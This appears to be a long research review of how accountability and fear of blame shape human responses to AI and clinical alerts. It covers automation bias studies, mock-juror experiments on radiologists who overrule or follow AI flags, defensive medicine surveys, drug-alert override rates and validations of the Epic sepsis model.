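*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological research on accountability between people. It found that accountability improved thinking mainly when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. The audience also had to care about how they reached the decision rather than about a particular result. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

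An earlier experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), helps explain why. People who know their audience's views and have not yet committed themselves can take the position the audience will accept, which requires little effort. People who don't know those views have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they think harder about the evidence. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said.

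People who receive a flag usually know the views of those they must answer to. A principal can guess what parents would say about an ignored gun alert, as can a bank employee what a regulator would say about an ignored transfer. Acting is then the easiest choice to defend, and thinking more about the evidence doesn't make it any easier. The audience's views can also push people the other way. In the advertising agencies studied in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability led research and accounts staff to give market research more weight in their predictions, but led creative staff to give it less. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. Staff in a workplace that is proud of its human expertise might therefore dismiss more flags if they were held more accountable.

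Tetlock and Mellers set out the cases for judging people by process and by outcome. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so judging people by them can be unfair and can encourage them to play safe by doing what everyone else does. Process rules can become rituals in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. For example, a form that records a check does not prove that anyone looked at the evidence. Tetlock and Mellers also describe the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which a forecaster who exaggerated a threat replies that underestimating it would have been far worse. Anyone who acts on every AI flag can use the same defence, and sometimes it is correct.

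Holding people accountable for outcomes can work well when feedback is good. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and their lead grew over time. But forecasters eventually learn whether each prediction came true, while needless actions on AI flags often go unnoticed. An employer who judges by outcomes will therefore mostly be judging missed problems.

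### Managers who admit to protecting themselves

Artinger and colleagues surveyed German managers, who have to answer for decisions as part of their jobs. Of those surveyed, 17% said that at least half of their most important decisions were defensive.

Of the 298 relevant examples the managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior team member despite being fairly confident this would harm the team, and reported that parts of the service had stalled for 16 months as a result. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from above, although an outsider was better qualified. Most managers, unlike most doctors, did not see legal consequences as an important reason for defensive decisions. So people can decide defensively without fearing an inquiry or a lawsuit. Someone might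 act on a doubtful AI flag just to avoid an argument with the colleague who forwarded it.

Some of the examples barely fit the definition of a defensive decision. One manager stayed with a poor IT supplier because finding a new one would have taken effort. Another did not send staff to the public health office because the wait for an appointment might be long. Both chose a worse option, but not obviously to protect themselves from blame. If others counted similar decisions, the survey's average of 2.5 defensive decisions in ten is too high as a measure of self-protection.

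Under-reporting would make the figure too low, and the way Artinger and colleagues recruited people could also have affected it. Each manager received the invitation from a superior and decided whether to pass it down. Perhaps 1,500 to 2,700 of the administration's roughly 20,000 managers received it, and 950 answered. Artinger and colleagues suspect that superiors who feared bad results were less likely to pass the invitation on. That is plausible, but managers annoyed by a culture of blame may also have been keener to reply.

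The survey found a modest correlation of −0.31 between defensive decisions and a team's approach to failure. All the factors in the fullest statistical model explained about 13% of the variation among managers. A later study, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues' *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), examined leadership and psychological safety, which is people's sense that they can admit mistakes without punishment. It estimated that the opportunities lost through defensive decisions were worth 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue, though this is a first estimate from a tool the researchers developed. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) objects that the abstract suggests cause and effect when the hypotheses concern correlation. If the honest teams simply had easier decisions to make, reducing blame may not help an employer as much as expected.

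*Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, uses data on insurance plans to study Italian officials who avoid useful decisions, or do nothing at all, for fear of personal losses. This evidence does not depend on officials admitting to the behavior.

### Reminders, explanations and the effort of checking

The broadest source on experiments with newer systems is Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, which reviews 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Romeo and Conti confirm some older findings about trust and attention, but also find that professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the demands of checking matter. Explanations of an AI's output often made the system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Technical explanations, and sometimes very simple ones,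 could even strengthen misplaced trust among inexperienced people.

Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting users to verify the output themselves, since people who put more effort into checking were less complacent about wrong recommendations. An earlier review they cite found that people rely too much on automation when its output is hard to verify. These findings are compatible, because an organisation can make checking easier by putting the relevant evidence within reach and still require the user to form a judgment from it.

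Reminding people of their responsibility seems to do less. In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did. Unlike the reminder, or the word "Verify" in the cockpit, the separate ratings gave people something new to look at and question.

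BrainFacts also describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, but these were under 2% of all readings, far less than the nine-point improvement. As in the simulated cockpit, the aid caused new errors but was still well worth using.

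The 35 studies can't show how common over-reliance is, because Romeo and Conti selected research that focused on it. The opposite error is also well documented. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms human judgment.

### Why the same behaviour fits both explanations

The early experiments did not separate what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak and strong automation bias. A student who never looked at the gauges showed the weak form, and one who saw the correct reading but followed the aid anyway showed the strong form. The researchers recorded button presses but not where the students looked, so the 65% figure combines the two. The remedies differ because the first student needs a reason to look and the second needs a reason to believe the reading. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly object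 to the word "over-reliance" because it can suggest the wrong cause and so lead to training or new procedures that do not address the real one.

Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the strong form to people trusting the machine too much, but self-protection could produce the same behaviour. A doctor who sees that a scan looks normal and still follows the AI may believe the AI knows better, or may believe it is wrong but that overruling it would put their career at risk. Researchers could tell these apart by asking people for a private judgment after they see the flag and comparing it with their recorded decision. If someone privately rejects the flag but officially acts on it, over-trust is a poor explanation.

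Neither motive requires the other. The students followed wrong recommendations when nobody would punish them for a mistake, and the German managers knowingly chose worse options in decisions that need not have involved any machine. It is much less clear how much each motive contributes when someone handles flags for a living. The students had no job to lose and no reason to fear one error more than the other, since they faced no penalty for either a missed gauge or a needless button press. A nurse or a school principal faces very different penalties for missing a problem and for acting needlessly.

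## Radiologists who disagree with an AI, as mock jurors judge them

Doctors face unequal penalties of this kind, and many say that fear of a lawsuit changes how they practise. Defensive medicine is a departure from sound practice mainly because of that fear. It includes ordering tests or referrals of little or no medical value, and avoiding risky procedures or patients who seem likely to sue.

The best-known survey was done in Pennsylvania in 2003, when malpractice insurance was expensive and uncertain there. David Studdert and colleagues questioned doctors in six specialties that are often sued, including radiology. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, according to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used imaging the patient did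 not need. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which paid for the survey, reported in *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) that specialists often used technology to create a record of the evidence for their judgement. Some radiologists had stopped reading mammograms.

Newer surveys also find high rates of defensive medicine, partly because they count even occasional defensive behaviour. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 84.4% of 211 doctors reported at least one defensive behaviour "sometimes" or more often, but only about 19% usually or always ordered unnecessary diagnostic tests. A meta-analysis by Zheng and colleagues, cited in *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, estimates that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practise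 defensively.

Doctors in surveys also report a mix of motives for defensive medicine. Among the German general practitioners in *The influence of fears of perceived legal consequences on general practitioners' practice*, 38% said that legal self-protection was often a reason for acting defensively, but 35% named worry about overlooking a serious illness and 34% a lack of time to talk to the patient. A doctor who orders a scan because the patient might be ill is not acting defensively in this report's sense. The MPS Foundation says that even the existence of defensive medicine remains controversial, after at least 1,000 journal articles.

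The strongest evidence that defensive medicine exists comes from the US military. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue, while their families and anyone treated at a civilian hospital could. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) estimated the effect of this immunity using hospital closures on military bases, which changed where people went for care. The immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that much of the saving seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests, and that the effect on total health spending was limited. So lawsuits probably cause some needless testing, but far less than a figure like 93% suggests.

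### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

An AI flag could strengthen that fear, because a patient's lawyer can point to it later. In May 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* that measured how much a dismissed flag might hurt a radiologist in court. They recruited 1,334 US adults to act as jurors and decide whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer, after which the patient died.

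The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The researchers varied only whether an AI was involved, whether it had flagged the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided against the radiologist in each version.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
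|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it passes as normal are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist had dismissed a correct flag, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and about 14 in the cancer case. Each group had roughly 130 people, so any single percentage could be off by about eight points, but the effect appeared in both cases. When the AI had missed the same thing as the radiologist, participants were not significantly less likely to side against the radiologist unless they also learned how rarely the AI missed anything.

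Bernstein calls the difference an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. A juror could reasonably hold a radiologist who dismisses an AI flag to a higher standard than one who has to notice the bleed without AI, because the flag is a warning and a reason to look again. How much higher should depend on how often such flags are right, but participants in the plain "AI flagged it" condition didn't have that figure.

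More than half of the participants sided against the radiologist even when no AI was involved, probably in part because of hindsight. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI flag probably adds to this effect, because it shows that the AI detected the abnormality at the time.

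### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

When participants in the bleed case learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who sided against the radiologist dropped by 24 points, to slightly below the level with no AI. In the cancer case, the drop was less than six points. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently. Until someone repeats the experiment with other conditions, a radiologist's lawyer can't count on an error rate to cancel the penalty.

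Bernstein thinks that people tend to treat AI as "magic", and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure. An AI that is wrong about only one in 100 of the scans it clears sounds excellent, yet telling participants this also helped the radiologist. They may have reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if such a good system missed it. The experiment did not test which explanation is right.

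Participants may also have been too ready to treat the 50% figure as an excuse, since a precision of 50% is high for a rare problem. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of emergency scans, reviewers confirmed a brain bleed in 176 of 3,902 examinations, or about 4.5%. Among patients like these, a flag with 50% precision would raise the probability of a bleed from about 4.5% to 50%, so a radiologist who receives one ought to look very hard at the scan.

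The right figure to disclose is also open to dispute, because precision depends on how common the disease is. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites typical rates for AI on chest X-rays, which catches 87% of abnormal ones and wrongly flags 11% of normal ones. At those rates, precision is about 89% if half of the patients have an abnormality, but only about 7% if one in 100 does. Lawyers for the two sides could each honestly quote one of these figures, so a jury would need the precision among patients like the one in the case.

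### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The same group's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, kept the AI's result constant and varied how the radiologist worked. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, the treating doctor needed a scan to rule out a bleed in the brain. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and then suffered irreversible brain damage.

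In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier bleed experiment when the radiologist used no AI.

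The harm and the mistake were identical, so these jurors gave some credit for how the radiologist reached the decision. That is process accountability, but only in part, since more than half still found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

It is less clear why the jurors favored the radiologist who read twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the suggestion that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but the radiologist overrode the AI in both versions. Jurors may simply have thought that two readings showed more effort. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the benefit comes from reading twice or from reading once before seeing the AI's result. Asking another group to judge a radiologist who looked twice with the flag already in view would help to settle that.

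In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between extra reading time and lower liability. If forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result is what matters, radiologists could read every scan once and take a second look only where the AI disagreed with them. That would take much less time than reading every scan twice, but the mock jurors in these experiments never judged a radiologist who worked that way.

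A jury's approval also doesn't show that a second reading helps patients. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer should keep a radiologist from anchoring on it. But Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that people who have committed themselves to a view tend to defend it, so a radiologist who has already concluded "no bleed" might look at the flag mainly for reasons to reject it. To learn whether a second reading helps, researchers would have to measure how accurately radiologists read real scans under each arrangement.

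### When the AI is wrong and the doctor follows it

In both of these experiments, the jurors judged misses, and every flag the AI raised was correct. An earlier experiment also included doctors who followed wrong AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every case, so the AI's advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when the doctor rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

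Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians stood in for the medical experts whom German courts appoint and rely on heavily. The table groups average ratings by the dose the patient received, and higher ratings mean that participants found the decision more reasonable.

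| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High dose, against the AI | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Participants in the 2020 sample rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was. They therefore judged a doctor who followed bad advice more favorably than one who gave the same treatment against good advice. This comes closer than the radiology experiments to showing that agreeing with an AI is the safer choice for a doctor.

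Among US adults in 2023, the AI's support added only 0.42 points for either dose, about two-thirds less than the first time. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their results as a successful replication, and the pattern did hold. The public may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, or slight differences in the samples and the wording of the question may explain the drop. German adults barely distinguished between a high dose given on the AI's advice and one given against it.

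The 2023 ratings were also fairly lenient, with even the least popular decision scoring above the midpoint of 4 in every group. In *NEJM AI*, by contrast, nearly three-quarters or more of the mock jurors sided against a radiologist who dismissed a flag, unless they knew the AI's error rate. People may be more forgiving about a choice of dose, where they expect doctors to use discretion, than about missing something in an image.

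Tobia and colleagues warn that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong can still lower that risk by rejecting its advice, because an unharmed patient has little reason to sue. The incentive to agree with the AI is therefore strongest when doctors are unsure, which is when checking would be most useful.

### Whether a record changes what radiologists do

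Studies of mock jurors can show that disagreeing with an AI is risky, but not that radiologists respond to the risk. The chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues gives some direct evidence on whether they do. Radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were using real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong, including eight false alarms.

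Radiologists recommended more needless CT scans when the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. They recommended one in 51.4% of readings of the eight false-alarm cases without AI, 80.5% with a false flag that they believed the program would delete afterwards, and 86.0% with the same flag on permanent record.

This resembles the test suggested in the first section, in which blame varies and the flags stay the same. Most of the increase, about 29 points, appeared even when nobody could later find the flag in the file, so the flag probably persuaded the radiologists. Keeping the flag on file added another 5.5 points, which looks like self-protection. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI seems the legally safe option when its result is on record.

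The smaller effect, 5.5 points, amounts to roughly two readings, because the analysis covered only five radiologists and about 40 readings of false alarms in each condition. It could be due to chance. The radiologists also knew that no patient could sue them, so a record could matter much more in real practice. Keeping a record may also influence radiologists when the AI misses a cancer. In those cases, they missed 33.0% of cancers with the AI's result on record and 26.7% without, although this difference was not statistically significant. A radiologist who wants to be seen agreeing with the AI will order fewer scans when it finds nothing.

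Some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Doctors in other fields have begun to think about such records too. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how documenting whether they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation could affect liability. Those interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) were unsure of the legal risk of even viewing a recommendation, so they would avoid referring to it.

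Fear of blame could thus make doctors follow an AI or refuse to look at it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which both happen. At intermediate levels of liability, doctors may use AI too little, mainly because of legal worries. At high levels they may use it too much, because the threat of liability has pushed the developer to make the AI more accurate. If the model is roughly right, a legislature that changes liability to improve the use of AI could easily make it worse.

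### How little the courts have decided

Real verdicts would be better evidence, but experts told Bettelheim (*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, 2026) that few legal precedents exist for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. In a related wrongful-death suit in Alabama over software that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, 2026).

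Recent cases without AI have had different outcomes. Carey's *Radiologists navigate perilous malpractice trends* reports that a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld a jury's verdict in favour of a radiologist who had not identified a lesion that later proved cancerous. The patient had died, so jurors do sometimes excuse a fatal miss. In another case, described in Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist's quick CT read convince jury*, jurors awarded $15.5 million after hearing that a radiologist had read a scan too quickly, which fits the finding that people give credit for visible care. The defence also objected that the second reviewer, who did report abnormalities, already knew that the patient had fared badly.

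People who read a page online are a poor substitute for a jury. They hear no expert witnesses, see no scans and do not deliberate with other jurors. Many also do not read closely. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of 2,060 participants for failing comprehension checks, though including them did not change the results. In a courtroom, a defence expert could explain why a careful radiologist might dismiss a flag, which might reduce the AI penalty, though a good expert for the patient might increase it.

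Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them. The experiments are still relevant, since both sides settle with a likely verdict in mind. A doctor's fear of being sued may depend even less on verdicts than settlements do, because many doctors know what a suit is like even if they have never faced a jury. Smith's *When will the lawsuit come?* reports that in 2022, 31.2% of US physicians, and 46.8% of those aged 55 or over, said they had been sued at some point in their careers.

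In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients even though the physicians used them as intended. It also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, which would give jurors the error rates that seemed to help in the bleed experiment. The liability protection could make agreeing with the AI an even safer choice if courts read "as intended" to mean following the AI's advice. It would then cover a doctor who accepted a false flag but not one who checked a flag and wrongly dismissed it.

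### The needless scan that no juror judged

None of the mock jurors judged a radiologist who acted on a false alarm. In the stroke case, a false alarm would be a scan with no bleed that the AI flagged as having one. If the radiologist deferred to the AI, the treating doctor would withhold t-PA, and a patient whom the drug could have helped would be left disabled. If jurors were equally hard on that radiologist, following every flag would give little legal protection. The chemotherapy results suggest that they would be more lenient, but choosing a dose is a different kind of decision from reading a scan, and the leniency had largely faded by 2023.

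The harm from most false alarms would not show up in a trial, because someone who has a needless CT scan or biopsy and gets a clear result will usually feel relieved and has little to sue for. Baird, in Penn State's account, says that when radiologists are reluctant to disagree with AI, patients face anxiety and discomfort from follow-up tests, and everyone who pays for healthcare shares the cost.

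This matters more because radiologists can often tell false flags from true ones. In the comparison of three bleed detectors, human readers could often dismiss false alarms easily. The flags were still useful, since the AI programs caught 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, including eight that a second radiologist also missed.

A Swedish trial shows how well AI flags can work when radiologists check them. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed about 106,000 women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms went to one radiologist and those with the highest scores went to two, and the radiologists decided whom to call back. In the other group, two radiologists read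 every mammogram without AI.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising the number of false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. The radiologists evidently dismissed many of the software's marks, because calling back every woman whose mammogram it marked would almost certainly have caused more false alarms.

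Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and never have caused harm. The number of cancers that turn up between screenings is a better sign of benefit, because screening failed to catch those in time. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial's results may also partly reflect Swedish law. Sweden compensates injured patients mainly through no-fault insurance, so a radiologist there who dismisses a flag has less reason to worry that a jury will later review the decision. American radiologists using the same software might call back more women. A trial could test this by recording how often radiologists in each country dismiss the same marks.

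## Drug and sepsis alerts in hospitals

Mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who dismissed a correct flag. Doctors who prescribe drugs run a similar risk many times a day, because prescribing software warns them when a new drug could interact badly with one the patient already takes, and it logs how they respond. By many estimates they override around nine in ten of these warnings, which suggests that fear of the log doesn't govern their behaviour.

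### How alert fatigue works

A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites a median override rate of 87% for drug-interaction alerts, with health systems ranging from 49% to 96%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* puts the rate at up to 90% and attributes this to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, a Canadian study, reports a newer count covering all medication alerts, in which staff saw 850,672 in 2023 and overrode 98%.

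Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by receiving too many warnings. At one large academic medical centre described in the first review, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and 92% of them, all but about four, later proved clinically insignificant. At two minutes each, handling all 48 properly would take more than an hour and a half per patient, nearly all of it wasted. Doctors who learn that most alerts are insignificant may start closing them unread and miss the four that matter. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about a third of the remaining ones would have mattered.

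A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, though. A doctor who overrode 43 of those 48 alerts, or 90%, could have been right every time, because 44 were insignificant. But the override rate would be the same if those 43 included all four alerts that mattered.

### Whether the overrides were right

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes several ways researchers can check whether an allergy alert was correct. Some read the reasons that doctors enter in the alert box. Others search patients' charts to see whether the patient received the drug. The allergy study also looked for earlier doses, since a patient who has already tolerated a drug is probably not allergic to it. Earlier doses are less useful for checking drug interaction alerts, because the danger can depend on the dose or on how well the patient's kidneys are working, and either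 may have changed since then. The reasons doctors enter are even weaker evidence, because doctors write them when they want to close the alert.

In many overrides, doctors say they plan to check further before acting. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 59.6%, and had to select a reason each time. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. An override rate counts all of these as ignored alerts. The selected reasons don't show whether the doctors followed through.

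Doctors clearly read some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 96% (912 of 949) when the patient had not taken such painkillers before, but only 40% when the patient had. They seem to have reasoned, much as the allergy researchers did, that a patient who had tolerated these drugs before could take them again, although someone who has tolerated a few doses could still come to harm from long use.

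### Why the useless alerts stay

*Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) traced the excess of alerts to software vendors' fear of lawsuits. Vendors' lawyers warned that patients might sue if they were harmed by a drug interaction the software didn't list, so vendors listed almost every interaction. Their contracts often stopped hospitals from changing the severity ratings, or shifted the legal risk of any change to the hospital. A hospital that switched off a low-value alert could therefore be liable for the rare case in which the alert would have helped.

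Doctors received more warnings than they could read, and each one they ignored was on record. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22". The vendor makes the defensive decision to flag everything. It is in much the same position as the employee in the opening cost model, because a false alarm does it almost no harm but takes up a doctor's time.

The lawsuits that people feared were rare. In one national database of jury verdicts, Ridgely and Greenberg found perhaps six to eight malpractice claims against doctors over drug interactions, compared with more than 10,000 results in a general search for medical malpractice. They also point out that a patient's lawyer could argue that the excessive number of warnings is itself a design defect, so vendors may have gained little protection from showing so many. Doctors did face some risk. In two appeal cases, courts faulted doctors who had not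 considered warnings in a standard drug handbook, and a warning on the doctor's own screen would presumably count for more.

Even so, most patients who suffer a medical error never sue, and only about 20% of those who sue win. That may be why the log has so little effect on doctors. Blame for a wrong override could be severe but will probably never come, and avoiding it would mean doing the work of heeding alerts dozens of times a day.

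Ridgely and Greenberg wanted experts to agree on a shorter list of clinically significant drug interactions, backed by professional bodies and the government. Doctors and vendors who used the list could then point to an accepted standard. Ridgely and Greenberg were less convinced that Congress should pass a "safe harbour" law shielding those who relied on the list, because they found no compelling evidence that using it would increase anyone's legal risk.

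Some hospitals now manage their alerts more actively. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital that searched for faulty alerts and found one that went off whenever doctors opened a medication list before the pharmacists had finished with it. The 98% override rate from 2023 suggests that many unhelpful alerts remain elsewhere. Doctors still have few court rulings on medical AI to guide them, but the record of ignored alerts may be less complete than they fear. When the Canadian researchers compared 65 overridden alerts with the patients' charts, only 88% matched, because some alerts were missing from the chart.

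### Sepsis scores, from 2021 to 2026

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Staff still gave antibiotics in time to 60% of the patients it missed. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis. An alert can help most when staff have not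 treated the sepsis promptly, which was true of only 183 flagged patients, or fewer than 3%.

Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. After a later Michigan study, its corresponding author, Jenna Wiens, said in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data the model uses probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis. For example, the first version counted antibiotics among its predictors. A nurse might take such an alert as a second opinion when it partly reflects what a doctor already suspected.

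Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. With the threshold set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's flags were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. Depending on the health system, the new version's correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This partly answers the worry that the model only flags patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis.

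With the new version, staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number, but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Even the improved precision may be overstated. The study counted patients as septic only if they had failing organs and doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived and that all four systems had already been using the old one.

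### Whether the alerts help patients

Sepsis alerts often speed up treatment, but it is less certain that they save lives. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine studies of AI tools in live use, four of them on sepsis. In a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

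The sepsis studies that found fewer deaths were not randomised. One compared patients whose doctors had confirmed the alert with patients whose doctors had not, and doctors may simply have confirmed alerts more readily for patients who were easier to diagnose. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality.

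Randomised trials have found mixed effects of sepsis alerts on treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a septic-shock alert that made almost no difference. Early treatment was given to 39.0% of patients when staff could see the alert and 38.9% when they could not.

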